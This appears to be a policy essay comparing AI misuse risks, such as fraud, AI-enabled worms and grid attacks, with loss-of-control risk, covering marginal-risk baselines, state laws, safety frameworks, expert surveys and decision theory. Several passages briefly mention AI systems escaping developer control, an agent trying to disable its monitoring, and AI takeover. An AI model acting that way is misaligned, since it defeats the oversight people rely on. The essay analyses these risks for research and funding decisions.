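American states have written absolute amounts into law, but these describe the harm from one incident rather than an increase in harm. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The contribution has to come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

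This definition leaves out most AI-enabled fraud, which consists of many separate incidents that people direct. The law mainly requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents. It doesn't forbid models that exceed the threshold.

"Materially contribute" looks like a looser standard than the but-for test, which may help with preemption, but a court would have to decide what the phrase means. The law also excludes information from a model if the public can get substantially similar information from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite a library book that contains the same instructions, but not a rival's chatbot.

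New York has adopted the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, according to the bill text published by the New York State Senate. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the state will enforce its law from January 2027. The maximum penalty will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million. These penalties are far smaller than the harm the law describes, so the law falls far short of making developers pay for the harm they cause.

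### What to compare a new model with

Kapoor and colleagues allowed for several comparisons, and the choice can change the answer completely. Suppose a country would have 100 frauds a year without AI. Over several years, companies release ten models, each of which raises the number of frauds by 3 per cent. AI prevents none, and everything else stays the same. After the tenth release there are about 134 frauds a year, because 1.03 multiplied by itself ten times is 1.344. The developer of the tenth model could report any of these figures:

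| Comparison | Frauds in the comparison | Frauds the tenth model seems to add |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 34.4 |
| The AI of an earlier year, after two releases | 106.1 | 28.3 |
| The best AI available just before the release | 130.5 | 3.9 |
| A competitor's similar model with weaker safeguards, released instead | 136 | −1.6 |

Using either of the first two figures would blame the tenth developer for what others did. The third figure is what the tenth model itself added, and the fourth makes that model's release appear to benefit the public. The fourth is fair only if the competitor would otherwise have released its own model and the tenth developer's model took the place of that model.

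Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish between comparing a model with a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023, and comparing it with a world that includes the riskiest models already available. They found that developers were inconsistent about which comparison they used. They warn that each model can look safe compared with the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable. They ask developers to state which comparison they are using and to be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it gets too high.

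The companies have reasons to avoid a fixed starting year. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its report *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* says a fixed standard could hold back a careful company while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, so a comparison with 2023 will become less accurate every year. The Forum concedes that comparing each model with what is already available can lead to "risk creep", in which small increases compound.

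Companies have combined the two approaches. At the time of the Forum's report, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 comparison when it first assessed a model's risk before safeguards, but allowed itself to reconsider the safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones.

### Comparing with a competitor's model

Williams and colleagues looked for such provisions in the safety frameworks of 13 organisations and found explicit or implied references to competitors' models in at least six, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Some are quite weak. Amazon, for example, asked whether a model gave help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", which might or might not include other companies' models.

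OpenAI's provision was the most detailed. If another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own, provided it judged that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic justified its provision on the grounds that it would add little to the risk in such a situation. It promised to acknowledge the total risk and to press the American government for regulation.

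These are the frameworks as they stood in October 2025. Companies revise them often, and Anthropic rewrote its own in February 2026, so some provisions may no longer be current.

The argument for lowering safeguards is reasonable in a narrow case. If every scammer already knows about a rival's chatbot, can switch to it easily and gains nothing from using both, a developer's strict safeguards prevent no fraud. Williams and colleagues doubt that all three conditions often hold. A criminal may know only the most famous chatbot, or may find an open model hard to set up. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful together than either alone.

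The argument fails for harms that users suffer directly. Suppose a rival's chatbot gives dangerous health advice to one user in a million and has 100 million users, so it harms 100 people. If a second company with 100 million other users lowers its safeguards to match, it harms 100 more. The harm to the rival's users doesn't make harm to the second company's users any less likely.

A company also has to know what its rivals have built. Judging even its own model is difficult. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. Rivals keep some of their safeguards secret, and a company that wants to spend less on its own has a motive to underrate theirs. Williams and colleagues add that one careless developer could lead all the others to relax their safeguards. They note that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator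 to let it cut safety measures because more passengers had died on a competitor's flights.

### Objections to marginal risk

Some critics object to judging developers by marginal risk at all. One objection is that "everyone else is doing it" is no excuse for endangering people's lives. A laboratory's careless handling of deadly viruses isn't acceptable just because another laboratory across town is equally careless.

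The laboratory example is convincing, but it isn't really an argument against marginal risk. If each laboratory has a 1 per cent chance of starting an epidemic in a year, two have a 1.99 per cent chance between them. The second adds 0.99 percentage points, almost all of its own risk, so judging it by marginal risk barely reduces its responsibility. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that having two AI systems that might escape control, rather than one, could roughly double the chance of an escape.

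Marginal risk becomes misleading when the harm is likely anyway. Suppose each of three developers independently has a 70 per cent chance of releasing a model that lets novices make a virus. The chance that at least one of them does is 97.3 per cent. With only two developers it would be 91 per cent, so each can truthfully say that it adds just 6.3 percentage points. The three additions come to 18.9 points, less than a fifth of the total, which leaves nobody responsible for most of the risk. The shares for smoking and asbestos, by contrast, added up to more than the whole.

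Defenders of marginal risk can reply that the 6.3-point figure is correct. If one developer stops and the others carry on, the chance falls only to 91 per cent, and anyone deciding alone needs to know that. Critics answer that developers shouldn't decide alone. If all three stopped, the whole 97.3 per cent would be eliminated, and a rule that lets each developer treat the others' recklessness as fixed makes an agreement to stop less likely. Koessler and colleagues similarly worry that each company may behave recklessly in part because it expects its competitors to.

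Both sides seem right about different decisions. Marginal risk is a sensible guide for a company that has tried and failed to get others to stop, but a poor basis for an industry standard or a law, because these are meant to change what all companies do.

Another objection is that a limit on each release is easy to evade. All ten of the 3 per cent releases would pass a rule that no model may raise fraud by more than 5 per cent, so a company could raise fraud by 34 per cent in ten steps. A limit on what each company adds in a year would prevent this, but it wouldn't limit the total added by all companies. If ten companies each raise fraud by 3 per cent a year, it rises by 34 per cent in the first year and is 81 per cent above its starting level after the second.

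*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule that European transport regulation uses to avoid this build-up. A new system must be no more dangerous than the best existing one. If ten new systems each add no risk, the total risk does not rise. But a new train usually replaces an old one, while an open-weight model stays in use after better models appear. The paper lists the accumulation of risk across developers as an unsolved problem.

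### A limit on the total

The obvious way to catch accumulation is to limit the total. Suppose the government of the country in the example caps frauds at 120 a year. After six releases there are 119.4 frauds a year. The seventh would raise the number to 123, so the government blocks it.

This stops the build-up, but it is hard on the seventh developer. Its model would be blocked for adding 3.6 frauds, while the first six models, which have added 19.4 between them, stay on the market. Fraud unrelated to AI can also exceed the limit. If it rose from 100 to 121, the government would have to block even a model that added no fraud.

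It would be fairer to limit only the harm that AI enables and divide the allowance among developers. Koessler and colleagues describe a comparable choice in American rules for rocket launches. Regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, then replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. An AI regulator could do the reverse and split an allowance of 20 frauds into ten shares of two. The first model, which adds three frauds, would then exceed its share long before the total reached 20, and its developer would be responsible only for the frauds its own model added.

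New companies would also need shares, which would have to be taken from other companies. Some of the harm also can't be attributed to any single developer. If ten models would each add 3 frauds to the original 100 on their own, their separate additions sum to 30. Together they add 34.4, because each model raises the total left by the previous ones by 3%. Dividing the remaining 4.4 equally is simple but unfair to the early developers, who could not have known what would follow.

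Only a government could make every developer keep to its share, and it would need comparable estimates from all of them. SB 53 already requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. To add up such assessments, an office would first have to make every developer measure risk against the same baseline.

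## Near-term misuse work compared with work on catastrophic AI risk

The catastrophic risks that developers assess under SB 53 mostly have a much smaller baseline than fraud. Fraudsters would still steal a great deal of money without AI. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. This could not happen without AI, so B is zero and the AI share of the harm is 100 per cent.

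Counting total harm favours some work on ordinary misuse. Suppose one measure cuts AI's part of a harm by 1 per cent and another cuts the whole harm by 1 per cent. If AI's share is 4 per cent, as in the FBI's figures, the second measure prevents 25 times as much damage as the first. For engineered epidemics in Righetti's AI scenario, where the share is about 85 per cent, it prevents only 1.2 times as much. For loss of control, where AI accounts for all the harm, the two measures prevent the same amount.

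Widening the class of harm to include nuclear wars and natural pandemics, which can also kill enormous numbers of people, would give loss of control a baseline. A stockpile of food might save lives after either, but research on making AI systems follow their developers' intentions does nothing about nuclear war. If a class should include only harms that the same measures could reduce, nuclear war doesn't belong in the comparison.

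### When near-term work gets credit for the baseline

Estimates of the benefit of work on present-day misuse should include harm that would occur without AI only if the work also stops crimes that don't involve AI. Better software patching meets this condition, unlike training a chatbot to refuse to write scam letters.

The $500 billion estimate covers all cybercrime, so it is a reason to consider patching, which can prevent attacks whether or not they use AI. Refusals by AI models can reduce only the harm that AI adds, so the cost of refusals should be weighed against that harm alone, as should the cost of research on loss of control.

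A general measure may also work less well against AI-enabled attacks than against ordinary ones. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, traditionally through a single flaw, so fixing that flaw stops it. Fortune's *A new AI-powered computer worm* (2026) describes a worm built by researchers at the University of Toronto that uses AI to look for different flaws as it spreads. It exploited nearly three-quarters of a simulated company network in a week without human help. Fixing one flaw wouldn't stop such a worm, though fixing many would presumably slow it down. A funder who expects attacks like this should assume that patching prevents a smaller fraction of the damage from AI-enabled attacks than from ordinary ones.

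### Worms: a large harm with a small baseline

Catastrophic misuse, such as the release of a destructive computer worm, lies between fraud and loss of control. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, GovAI, July 2026) studies worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. It estimates that two of these, WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017, cost roughly $1 billion and $10 billion. No other data-damaging worm since 2009 has cost as much as $1 billion, so the historical average cost is on the order of $1 billion a year.

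Both worms relied on hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the tools in April 2017, and both attacks followed within two months. Halstead and Righetti conclude that such tools, which they call elite exploits, are the main thing that would-be attackers lack. An elite exploit spreads without anyone clicking on anything, gives the attacker extensive control of each machine, and works against widely used software. The other steps in making a worm are much easier, often by a factor of ten or more.

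If AI could supply elite exploits, many more people could launch an attack, and some probably would. Individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, before better security made this much harder.

The report considers a scenario in which anyone can download an AI model that has no safeguards. The AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to produce an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. Under the report's risk model, which combines the attackers' abilities, their willingness to attack and the likely damage, AI adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm.

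Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, with 17 to 21 people answering in each round. The baseline in the survey is a world in which AI stops improving. The baseline probabilities in this table are calculated from the reported increases of 3.5 and 3 times:

| | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more in 2026, baseline | about 12% | about 5% |
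| The same chance in the AI scenario | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms in 2026, baseline | $15bn | $10bn |
| Expected damage in the AI scenario | $67bn | $33bn |

Based on these answers, AI would account for between two-thirds and four-fifths of the risk. A measure that also cut the baseline risk would be credited with somewhat more benefit, but the increase would be far smaller than the factor of 25 for ordinary cybercrime.

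The dollar amounts are less reliable than the proportions. The baseline damage in the survey is at least ten times the historical average, and Halstead and Righetti find it implausible. They put more weight on their other estimates, which suggest that AI would add billions of dollars a year in damage. Even $10 billion is only 2 per cent of the estimate for all cybercrime. But most of the expected damage comes from rare, very large attacks, and they think worse versions of the 2017 worms could have cost around $100 billion each. WannaCry did so little damage partly because its makers accidentally included a kill switch, which halted it after seven hours.

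The survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026, and respondents expected AI to reach the level in the scenario around 2030 or a little later. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview a few months after the survey ended. Halstead and Righetti now consider those forecasts conservative, and find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview, without safeguards, would already reach that level.

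The median respondent thought that keeping the model private and adding safeguards would reduce the risk, mainly by stopping less skilled hackers. The median respondent also thought that giving selected defenders the model four months early would reduce the risk, although several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough. Respondents disagreed widely about how much either policy would help. Faster patching might also help, because the paper predicts that better AI tools will increase the risk mostly in the first two weeks to three months, before most users have installed the fixes.

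### The power grid: a large harm that AI may not make much likelier

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, also from July 2026, considers a cyberattack on the American grid that does $100 billion of damage. This would require a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week, which is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. If disruption means people multiplied by days, the worst attack so far was comparable to 10,000 people losing power for a week.

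Attacks on infrastructure have continued since then. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks*, Iranian hackers broke into a British power plant in July 2026 and shut it down for four days. That month, cyberattacks also hit more than 100 American water facilities. In August, the American government's cybersecurity agency warned that hackers were using AI-generated code against critical infrastructure. These incidents are a good reason to worry about smaller attacks, but shutting down one power plant is a far smaller event than a week without power for 100 million people.

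The grid scenario has no equivalent of the elite exploit. Attackers would have to physically damage critical equipment, or trigger a cascading blackout and then keep the grid from recovering. Either way, the main difficulty is coordinating many different skills across attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets. An AI system that enabled amateurs to do this would probably pose more serious dangers elsewhere. The most capable states may already be able to do it, but fear of retaliation holds them back, so it isn't clear that making an attack easier would make it more likely.

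GovAI therefore considers the $100 billion scenario a poor trigger for expensive measures aimed specifically at it. Attacks causing $10 billion in damage look qualitatively easier to carry out and may be a more useful threshold. A funder who wants to protect the grid has another reason to prefer general measures, because spare equipment and faster repairs would also help after a storm.

### What 272 experts expect by 2030

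For the most comprehensive recent survey of AI risks, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to cyberattacks. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then change their answers.

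On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, assuming no additional measures specific to AI. They put the chance at 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks and about 17 per cent for misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. Misalignment is the most discussed route to loss of control. The experts estimated that "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures by governments and companies would lower these figures to 12 and 9 per cent.

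The experts thus expected sensible measures to remove a little under half of each risk. This is weak evidence that the two risks are equally easy to reduce, because each expert had to imagine the measures. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost.

The word "catastrophic" also covers a wide range of events. A risk qualified if it killed more than a million people, caused more than $100 billion in financial losses, or did comparable damage to something like democracy. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because some risks already exceeded that every year.

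At an estimated $500 billion a year, cybercrime would cost $2.5 trillion over the five years, so AI would need to add only 4 per cent to reach $100 billion. An expert who added up ordinary crimes could therefore predict a catastrophe without expecting any single disaster, while another might have answered the same question with a pandemic in mind. The 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks can't be read as the chance of mass deaths, so multiplying it by a billion lives would be a mistake.

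The panel may also have been unusually worried, since some experts volunteered and everyone rated only risks in their own areas of expertise. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030, but for far worse events, such as the deaths of 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that at least one of the 18 catastrophes is likely to happen, because they did not ask for that probability and the risks are probably correlated.

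### One chance in 20 million

To compare a reduction in cybercrime with a small reduction in the chance of a disaster, one needs a common unit. Suppose that preventing a death is worth $10 million, which is close to the value that American regulators use when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. A billion deaths would then be a loss of

1 billion × $10 million = $10 quadrillion.

A programme that cuts cybercrime by 0.1 per cent saves $0.5 billion a year. Work on catastrophic risk would be worth as much if it lowered the yearly chance of a billion deaths by

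$0.5 billion ÷ $10 quadrillion = 1 in 20 million.

In other words, the work would have to prevent 50 deaths a year on average, almost always by preventing none at all. The same calculation for other programmes gives:

| Near-term programme | Yearly saving | Equivalent cut in the yearly chance of a billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts AI-enabled cybercrime of $20bn by 0.1% | $20 million | 1 in 500 million |
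| Cuts all cybercrime by 0.1% | $0.5 billion | 1 in 20 million |
| Cuts all cybercrime by 2% | $10 billion | 1 in 1 million |
| Ends all cybercrime | $500 billion | 1 in 20,000 |

The first two rows show how much difference the baseline makes. Because the second programme reaches all cybercrime, it sets a bar 25 times higher for the catastrophic work. That bar is still very low, and it stays low even if the assumptions change a good deal. For example, if preventing a death is worth $1 million instead of $10 million, the bar rises only to 1 in 2 million.

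People who favour work on catastrophic risks conclude that almost any serious effort would do more good than the cut in cybercrime. If the yearly chance of a billion deaths from AI is 1 in 1,000, a programme needs to remove only one part in 20,000 of that risk to match the cut. A few researchers could plausibly do this by finding one useful technique. On this view, it would be strange to reject the work because its benefits are hard to measure, since they could be thousands of times smaller than hoped and still be greater than those of the cut in cybercrime.

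Sceptics draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same number. No experiment could distinguish a programme that lowers the risk by 1 in 20 million from one that has no effect or slightly raises it. If any project can meet the standard by claiming a tiny effect on a huge disaster, meeting it is no evidence that the project is good. A bank can at least measure whether its customers lost less money. The next section covers whether spending decisions should rest on probabilities this small at all.

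The low bar can also favour near-term work. If a programme to patch hospital computers reduced the annual probability of a disaster caused by an escaped AI system by 1 in 20 million, that side effect would be worth as much as the $0.5 billion saving. Anyone who accepts the calculation should therefore consider each near-term measure's effect on the largest risks, as well as its ordinary savings, when comparing it with work to prevent a catastrophe.

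### Measures that serve both aims

Several measures plausibly reduce both misuse and loss of control. *The cruel trade-off between AI misuse and AI x-risk concerns*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists outside audits of AI models, licences for developers, keeping models closed, controls on the computing power used to train them, and protection against jailbreaks.

A licensing authority could reject a model because it helps terrorists or because its developer can't control it. Protecting a model's weights from theft keeps them from criminals, and similar security could make it harder for the model to copy its own weights elsewhere.

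The two aims conflict over how fast to develop AI. Someone who mainly fears that the wrong people will get powerful AI first has reason to want a more responsible developer to race ahead. But someone who thinks misalignment will take a long time to solve would see racing as among the worst things a developer can do, as *The cruel trade-off between AI misuse and AI x-risk concerns* points out. The post also argues that preventing misuse should take much less engineering on the model itself than preventing accidents.

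*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some techniques for aligning AI may increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A technique that makes a system do what its user wants also makes it more useful to a user who wants to make a weapon. The paper doesn't treat this as a reason to abandon alignment, because such a technique may reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of misuse.

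The paper recommends looking for methods that make a takeover less likely without giving users such precise control over what an AI system does. One candidate is AI control, which aims to keep a system from doing serious damage even if it is misaligned. The paper also recommends that researchers who publish alignment techniques include a short assessment of how others could misuse them. A funder could easily ask for one.

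### Whether misuse safeguards reduce the largest risks

AI safety researchers disagree about how much safeguards against misuse help prevent catastrophes. The dispute is mostly about safeguards such as refusals and jailbreak filters on models that people use through a company's own servers.

Some researchers think these safeguards address only a small part of the danger. A determined group could use a stolen model, another company's model, or an open-weight model, which by one estimate is 6 to 12 months behind the best private ones. Companies also have commercial reasons to prevent misuse without any help from philanthropists. An attacker would probably need to send a model a huge number of requests to do enormous damage through cybercrime, so governments might notice and restrict access before the damage became catastrophic. This last argument is weaker for biological weapons and computer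 worms, where one success could be enough.

A different criticism is that the most dangerous users may be the authorised ones. Filters that stop a terrorist would not stop a government or a company's own leaders from using AI to seize power. Presenting the filters as a solution to misuse in general may therefore draw attention away from the larger problem.

Defenders of misuse safeguards reply that much of the work carries over to misalignment. A system that watches for users trying to build a weapon could also watch for an AI agent trying to disable its monitoring. Safeguards can also spread between companies if one publishes its methods and others feel pressure to match them. Some defenders add that the field is growing quickly and needs more kinds of work than it could have justified when it had only a dozen researchers. One of them suggested that research on making models robust against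 attacks should take up no more than 5 or 10 per cent of the field's work.

An invented example shows how close the comparison can be. Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophic misuse is 1 in 1,000. Half of that risk involves open-weight or stolen models, and one company's service accounts for a third of the rest. New safeguards stop 60 per cent of the attempts on that service, but half of the people they stop succeed with another model. The safeguards remove

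0.5 × 1/3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 5 per cent

of the risk, or 5 chances in 100,000. Suppose the same staff could instead reduce a misalignment risk of 2 in 1,000 by 3 per cent, which is 6 chances in 100,000. Misalignment work is slightly better here, but it would be slightly worse if it reduced the risk by 2 per cent. Both options clear the bar of 1 in 20 million by a factor of about 1,000, so the bar is no help in choosing between them. The choice depends on how far each kind of work carries over to other companies and other risks, which is what the researchers disagree about.

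*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds most of the components of loss of control that it examines only weakly plausible. It warns that overestimating the risk could divert regulators from harms that are more immediate and easier to measure, but it supports sustained research because the remaining uncertainty is too large to ignore. It also recommends analysing misuse and loss of control separately, since the danger in misuse comes from people outside the system, while in loss of control it comes from the system itself.

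The two kinds of work compete when they need the same people or resources. Inside an AI company, a team that builds misuse filters may want the same engineers and computing power as a team that studies misalignment. A foundation's money can go to either. But a bank's fraud staff could not do alignment research, and few alignment researchers would be much use at a rural hospital that is months behind on its software updates. Measures against a whole class of harm therefore take very few people away from work on catastrophic AI risk, while chatbot safeguards, which reduce only the harm that AI adds, compete with that work most directly.

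## How much weight a speculative estimate can bear

In expected value, lowering the yearly chance of a billion deaths by 1 in 20 million is worth as much as saving $0.5 billion in cybercrime losses, but nobody could measure whether a grant had lowered the chance by that much. Philanthropists and philosophers have argued for years about how much weight to give a guess like this relative to a measurement.

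### Pulling an estimate towards the typical project

Holden Karnofsky argued against taking such guesses at face value in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). GiveWell, which he co-founded, recommends charities, and critics had complained that it favored those with good evidence over those with higher but rougher estimates. Karnofsky compared the rough estimates to reviews of a new restaurant. Three reviews averaging 5 stars are a weaker recommendation than 200 averaging 4.75.

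The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate handled this problem by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

The imaginary reviews are a simple kind of prior, which is what one would believe about an option before seeing the estimate for it. Charities have no number of reviews to go by, so Karnofsky weights the prior and the estimate by the inverse of their variances. (The variance is the square of the standard deviation, or SD.) Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him:

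adjusted estimate = (estimate ÷ error variance + prior mean ÷ prior variance) ÷ (1 ÷ error variance + 1 ÷ prior variance)

Projects can differ enormously in how much good they do per dollar, so a convenient scale is one where each extra point means ten times as much good. If the prior has a mean of 0, representing a typical project, and an SD of 1, about two-thirds of projects are between a tenth and ten times as good as the typical one.

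Suppose a speculative project against AI catastrophes has an estimate of 4, or ten thousand times as good as typical, with an error SD of 3. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. A well-measured scheme against fraud has an estimate of 1 and an error SD of 0.5. The adjusted estimates are:

speculative: (4 ÷ 9) ÷ (1 ÷ 9 + 1) = 0.4

measured: (1 ÷ 0.25) ÷ (1 ÷ 0.25 + 1) = 0.8

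When the estimates are converted back, the speculative project is about 2.5 times as good as a typical one, and the measured project is 6.3 times as good. The measured project ranks higher even though its original estimate was a thousand times lower.

But these are medians, and expected value needs the mean. The mean is higher because a project that turns out ten times better than the median gains much more than one that turns out ten times worse loses. The gap between mean and median grows with the uncertainty that remains after the adjustment, which is a variance of 0.9 for the speculative project and 0.2 for the measured one. On this scale,

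mean = 10^(adjusted estimate + 1.15 × remaining variance).

That gives about 27 for the speculative project and 11 for the measured one, so on means the speculative project wins.

About 69 per cent of that 27 comes from a chance of less than 5 per cent that the project is more than 100 times as good as a typical one. The ranking therefore depends on how common one thought such projects were to begin with:

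| Prior | Speculative: median | Speculative: mean | Measured: median | Measured: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD of 1 | 2.5 | 27 | 6.3 | 11 |
| SD of 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| SD of 1, but no project over 100 times typical | 2.2 | 8.9 | 6.3 | 10.2 |

With either of the last two priors, the measured project also has the higher mean. Nobody has the data to say which prior is right for work on AI catastrophes.

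Under the prior in the top row, an unexamined project has a mean of about 14, higher than the measured fraud scheme's 11, even though the measurement suggests that the scheme is well above typical. Most of the average under this prior comes from rare, enormous successes, and the measurement has made it less likely that the scheme is one of them.

David Barry, who commented on Karnofsky's post, showed how much the spread in cost-effectiveness matters for real charities. He started from a rough figure of $100 to save a life by treating the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, and assumed that this described one of the best 5 per cent of charities treating it. A typical one would then save a life for about $260 if nearly all of them fall within a factor of 10 of each other, and for $4,500 if they span a factor of 10,000.

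Karnofsky got a much stronger result by working with ordinary amounts instead of logarithms and assuming a normal (bell-shaped) prior, for which the mean and median are the same. If someone claims a value of X and the error is as large as X, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 10 then counts for about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 for about 0.001. In "Pascal's mugging", a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get them. Karnofsky used the formula to argue that the more people the stranger threatens, the less the threat should count.

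The philosopher Toby Ord agreed in the comments that people should adjust estimates towards a prior, but said that the right distribution for the mugger is neither normal nor log-normal. He also pointed out that some health programmes do net harm, which a logarithmic scale can't represent. Some AI safety projects presumably do net harm too.

Some shrinkage is clearly right, whatever the exact prior, because funders look for the highest estimate. Suppose 20 projects are equally good and each estimate has an error SD of 1 on the base-10 logarithmic scale. The highest estimate will typically be nearly 70 times too high. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse wrong way reductions* (2019) discusses how this problem, the "optimizer's curse", affects philanthropists.

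### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Suppose a safety rule lowers the risk of death for each of a billion people by 1 in 20 million, and their risks are independent. The rule will save about 50 lives, and almost certainly between 25 and 75. A grant that lowers the chance of a single disaster killing all billion people by 1 in 20 million also saves 50 lives on average, but it will almost certainly save nobody. According to expected value theory, the rule and the grant are equally good, and a grant that lowered the chance of a disaster by a trillion times less would be better than either if enough lives were at stake.

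Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of enabling infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Expected value theory favours the research, even if the chance is far smaller than one in a trillion. Wilkinson uses "fanaticism" for the general view that, for any guaranteed benefit and any probability above zero, there is some finite benefit so large that having that probability of getting it is better than the guarantee.

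Most people find this absurd, but it is hard to avoid. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives the example of a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9 per cent of the time. He then offers 100 years for another small cut in probability, and so on. Each swap looks like an excellent deal. The person dies that night after accepting 50,000 of them, because the final ticket, though it promises an unimaginable number of years, has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working.

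Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to weigh small chances of large prizes must give up something plausible. A *reckless* theory accepts that, for any sure thing, a tiny chance of a big enough prize is better. A *timid* theory says that at some point no increase in the prize can make up for a tiny drop in its probability. A theory can avoid both only by denying that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

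One way to be timid is to put an upper limit on how much value there can be. Suppose 10 billion happy years is already very close to the limit. One gamble on a coin toss gives 10 billion happy years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. A second gamble gives 10^70 times as many happy years for heads, but adds one second of misery for tails. Under this theory, the second gamble is worse, because the limit makes the extra happy years worth less than avoiding the extra second of misery.

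A limit also makes choices depend on things nobody can change. If the world has already contained enormous numbers of wonderful lives, its value is close to the limit, and helping someone today adds almost nothing. In Wilkinson's version of this problem, the "Egyptology objection", a donor might have to study how well the ancient Egyptians lived before deciding whom to help now.

Another way to be timid is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The simplest form of this rule fails because one can divide any outcome into many slightly different ones, each too unlikely to count. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes. But then saving one life with a probability just above the threshold is at least as good as saving any number of lives with a probability just below it.

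A threshold could also make a funder's decisions inconsistent in practice. A thousand grants that each lower the chance of a disaster by 1 in 20 million would together lower it by 1 in 20,000. A funder who ignored anything below 1 in a million would reject each grant separately but might approve a programme containing all of them. According to *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that the case for work on the far future can hold even if we discount small probabilities.

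Wilkinson adds a dilemma for anyone who rejects fanaticism. Suppose that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving people is never better than saving 1,000 people for certain, no matter how many it might save. If such a chance could still be better than saving one person for certain, then multiplying the numbers of people saved by 1,000 reverses the preference, although the structure of the choice is the same. If it couldn't be better than saving one person, or than even a much smaller sure benefit, the theory must be absurdly sensitive to small differences in probability. Somewhere between one in a billion and certainty, there will be two probabilities, as close together as one likes, where the higher chance of a trivial benefit is at least as good as the lower chance of an astronomical one.

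Accepting recklessness also causes problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on weak assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward. Another problem arises with gambles like the St Petersburg game, which pays 2 with a probability of a half, 4 with a probability of a quarter, 8 with a probability of an eighth, and so on. The average payout is infinite, so the game seems better than any prize it can pay, and a player would rather swap whatever she wins for a new ticket. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable because nobody can satisfy them in full generality.

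Most work on AI catastrophes doesn't depend on who is right about this. Even the lowest of the tournament forecasts for extreme disasters by 2030, 0.01 per cent, or 1 in 10,000, is far higher than the chance of winning with the devil's last ticket. The difference one grant makes does look tiny, but many ordinary decisions, such as voting, also have a small chance of making a large difference. The paradox is a serious objection only to people who say the work would be worthwhile however small the chance. Karnofsky had met such people, who told him that any imaginable probability of preventing human extinction was enough.

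### When even the direction of the effect is unclear

Shrinkage and fanaticism are about how much a project helps. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves asks whether we can know that a project helps at all once we count all of its later effects.

Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. That can change which children they conceive, and one of those children might become a dictator. But it's just as plausible that *not* helping her would produce the dictator. The two possibilities cancel out in the expected value, so Greaves thinks this "simple" cluelessness is harmless.

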